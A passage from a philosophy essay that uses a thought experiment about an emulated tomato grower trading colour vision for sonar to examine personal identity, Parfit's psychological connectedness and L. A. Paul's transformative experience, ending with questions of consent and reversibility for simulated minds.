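*Learning to see after early and extended blindness*, a review, describes a more recent study in which Kalia and colleagues asked people how treatment had changed their lives after 5 to 22 years without sight. Almost all reported improvements, so despair like S.B.'s is not an inevitable result of gaining a sense. These people had been blind for far less time than S.B., and the review suggests that long blindness and unrealistic expectations probably make the adjustment harder. The participants were also looking back on their earlier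 lives after treatment, so their answers can't show whether their values had changed.

### Sonar in exchange for colour

Suppose a simulated brain emulates a woman who grows tomatoes and judges them by their redness. Designers give her sonar and take away her colour vision, either in one night or over a simulated year. Assume that she can have experiences and learn.

If the change happens overnight, she wakes up remembering yesterday and walks out to rows of tomatoes that now look grey. She picks the wrong ones until she learns to judge ripeness by smell and softness. The echoes probably seem like odd noises at first, and then she learns to use them to locate the posts in the dark. Her self-model is briefly out of date, because she still expects to judge a tomato at a glance.

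If the change takes a year, the designers weaken her colour signals by 1/365 of their original strength each day and strengthen her sonar by the same amount. She has time to learn new habits before the old ones fail, and her self-model can adjust to the change, as it can with the slowly lengthening arm. But she may not notice what she is losing. If her memories of colour fade at the same rate, she might sincerely say at the end of the year that tomatoes had always looked more or less the way they do now.

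| Meaning of "self" | Overnight | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical identity | Survives, unless branching rules it out | Survives, with the same exception |
| Psychological continuity | Survives if her memories and character last the night | Survives, though December may have fewer links to January |
| Self-model | Disrupted until she learns what she can now do | Adjusts as it goes |
| Bare subject | Someone has experiences before and after | The same |

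Pace could make a difference to continuity in a more extreme case. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggested that two days are strongly connected if at least half as many direct connections hold between them as hold over a normal day. Suppose the edit eventually destroys 60% of her connections, leaving ordinary forgetting aside. If that happens in one night, only 40% remain and the chain breaks. Spread evenly over a year, each day keeps a fraction

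$$0.4^{1/365} \approx 0.9975$$

of the connections from the day before, and the chain never comes close to breaking. Yet the woman in December has exactly as much in common with the woman in January as she would have had after the single night. Parfit thought the connections themselves were what mattered most, so going slowly shouldn't reassure him very much. It would reassure someone who only wanted an unbroken chain.

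Losing colour would probably destroy far less than sixty per cent. Even at his lowest, S.B. remained strongly connected to his earlier self, and part of his unhappiness came from comparing his present self with his earlier one.

### Agreeing to an experience that one can't assess

Even if the tomato grower would survive on every account, she might want to know whether she would be glad of the change. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices nobody can fully know this in advance. She calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it and if it also fundamentally changes what they care about. She thinks the person, strictly speaking, survives such an experience but becomes a different self. Her examples include having a child, and in *Whose Preferences?* (2020) she adds gaining sight after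 lifelong blindness.

*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* objects that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. The tomato grower has seen black-and-white films, so she can partly imagine losing colour, and she may have noticed how her footsteps sound near a wall. This reply works well for familiar changes. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gaining or losing a sense is the hardest case for such replies, because people may have no experience similar enough to build on.

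She could instead ask simulated brains that already had sonar. If all of them were pleased with it, she might reasonably choose it without knowing what it was like. But the philosopher Sarah Moss points out that such statistics are a guide only for people who know they aren't exceptions, and before a transformative experience people may not know what would make them exceptions. S.B., who had been blind for fifty years, could have learned little about his own case from a finding that almost everyone benefits from sight.

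The change may even alter the preferences she would use to judge it. Paul discusses a Mrs Black, who decides while healthy that she wouldn't want life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognise her family. She later develops dementia and doesn't recognise them, but she is content and wants the treatment. Paul thinks each self has its own preference and no higher preference settles the conflict.

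The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's solution is to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves. As a simplified example, suppose the tomato grower would always rate her present life at 8 out of 10 if nothing changed. Before the edit she rates life with sonar and no colour at 3, but afterwards she would rate it at 9. If her earlier self gets a weight of $w$ and her later self gets the rest, the altered life is worth

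$$3w + 9(1 - w) = 9 - 6w$$

This is more than 8 only if $w$ is less than 1/6. The answer depends on how much weight each self gets, which the formula doesn't determine. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats future selves like other people, when the difficulty is that they are supposed to be oneself. It is also unclear whether a 9 from the later self means the same as a 9 from the earlier one.

The tomato grower therefore can't give the fully informed consent that she could give to a repair of her virtual roof. The same is true of some choices people already face. Tubig and Klein, in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, ask whether enhancing a person's thinking through brain stimulation might be transformative too. Partly informed consent can still be worth having. Paul suggests that someone may choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they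 will become. The tomato grower could agree to that, but only if nobody had promised her that she would like the result.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit advised people facing choices of this kind to take smaller steps and keep the option of going back. With a simulated brain, designers could save its state, let it try sonar for a week and then restore it. But the restored brain would remember nothing of the week, so it would be no better informed. If designers kept the memory and reversed only the sensory edit, the brain would know more, but the week might already have changed what it wanted. They could also run the trial on a copy and ask for its opinion, but once it had answered, the copy might not want to give up its new sense or its existence.

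In the year-long version, the designers would need the tomato grower's agreement more than once, because she might change her mind in June. But by then they would have partly altered her tastes, and she might not remember red well enough to miss it. In January, she could ask them to keep a record of how she describes her tomatoes, play it back to her each month, and stop the changes if she no longer understands why she used to care about red.
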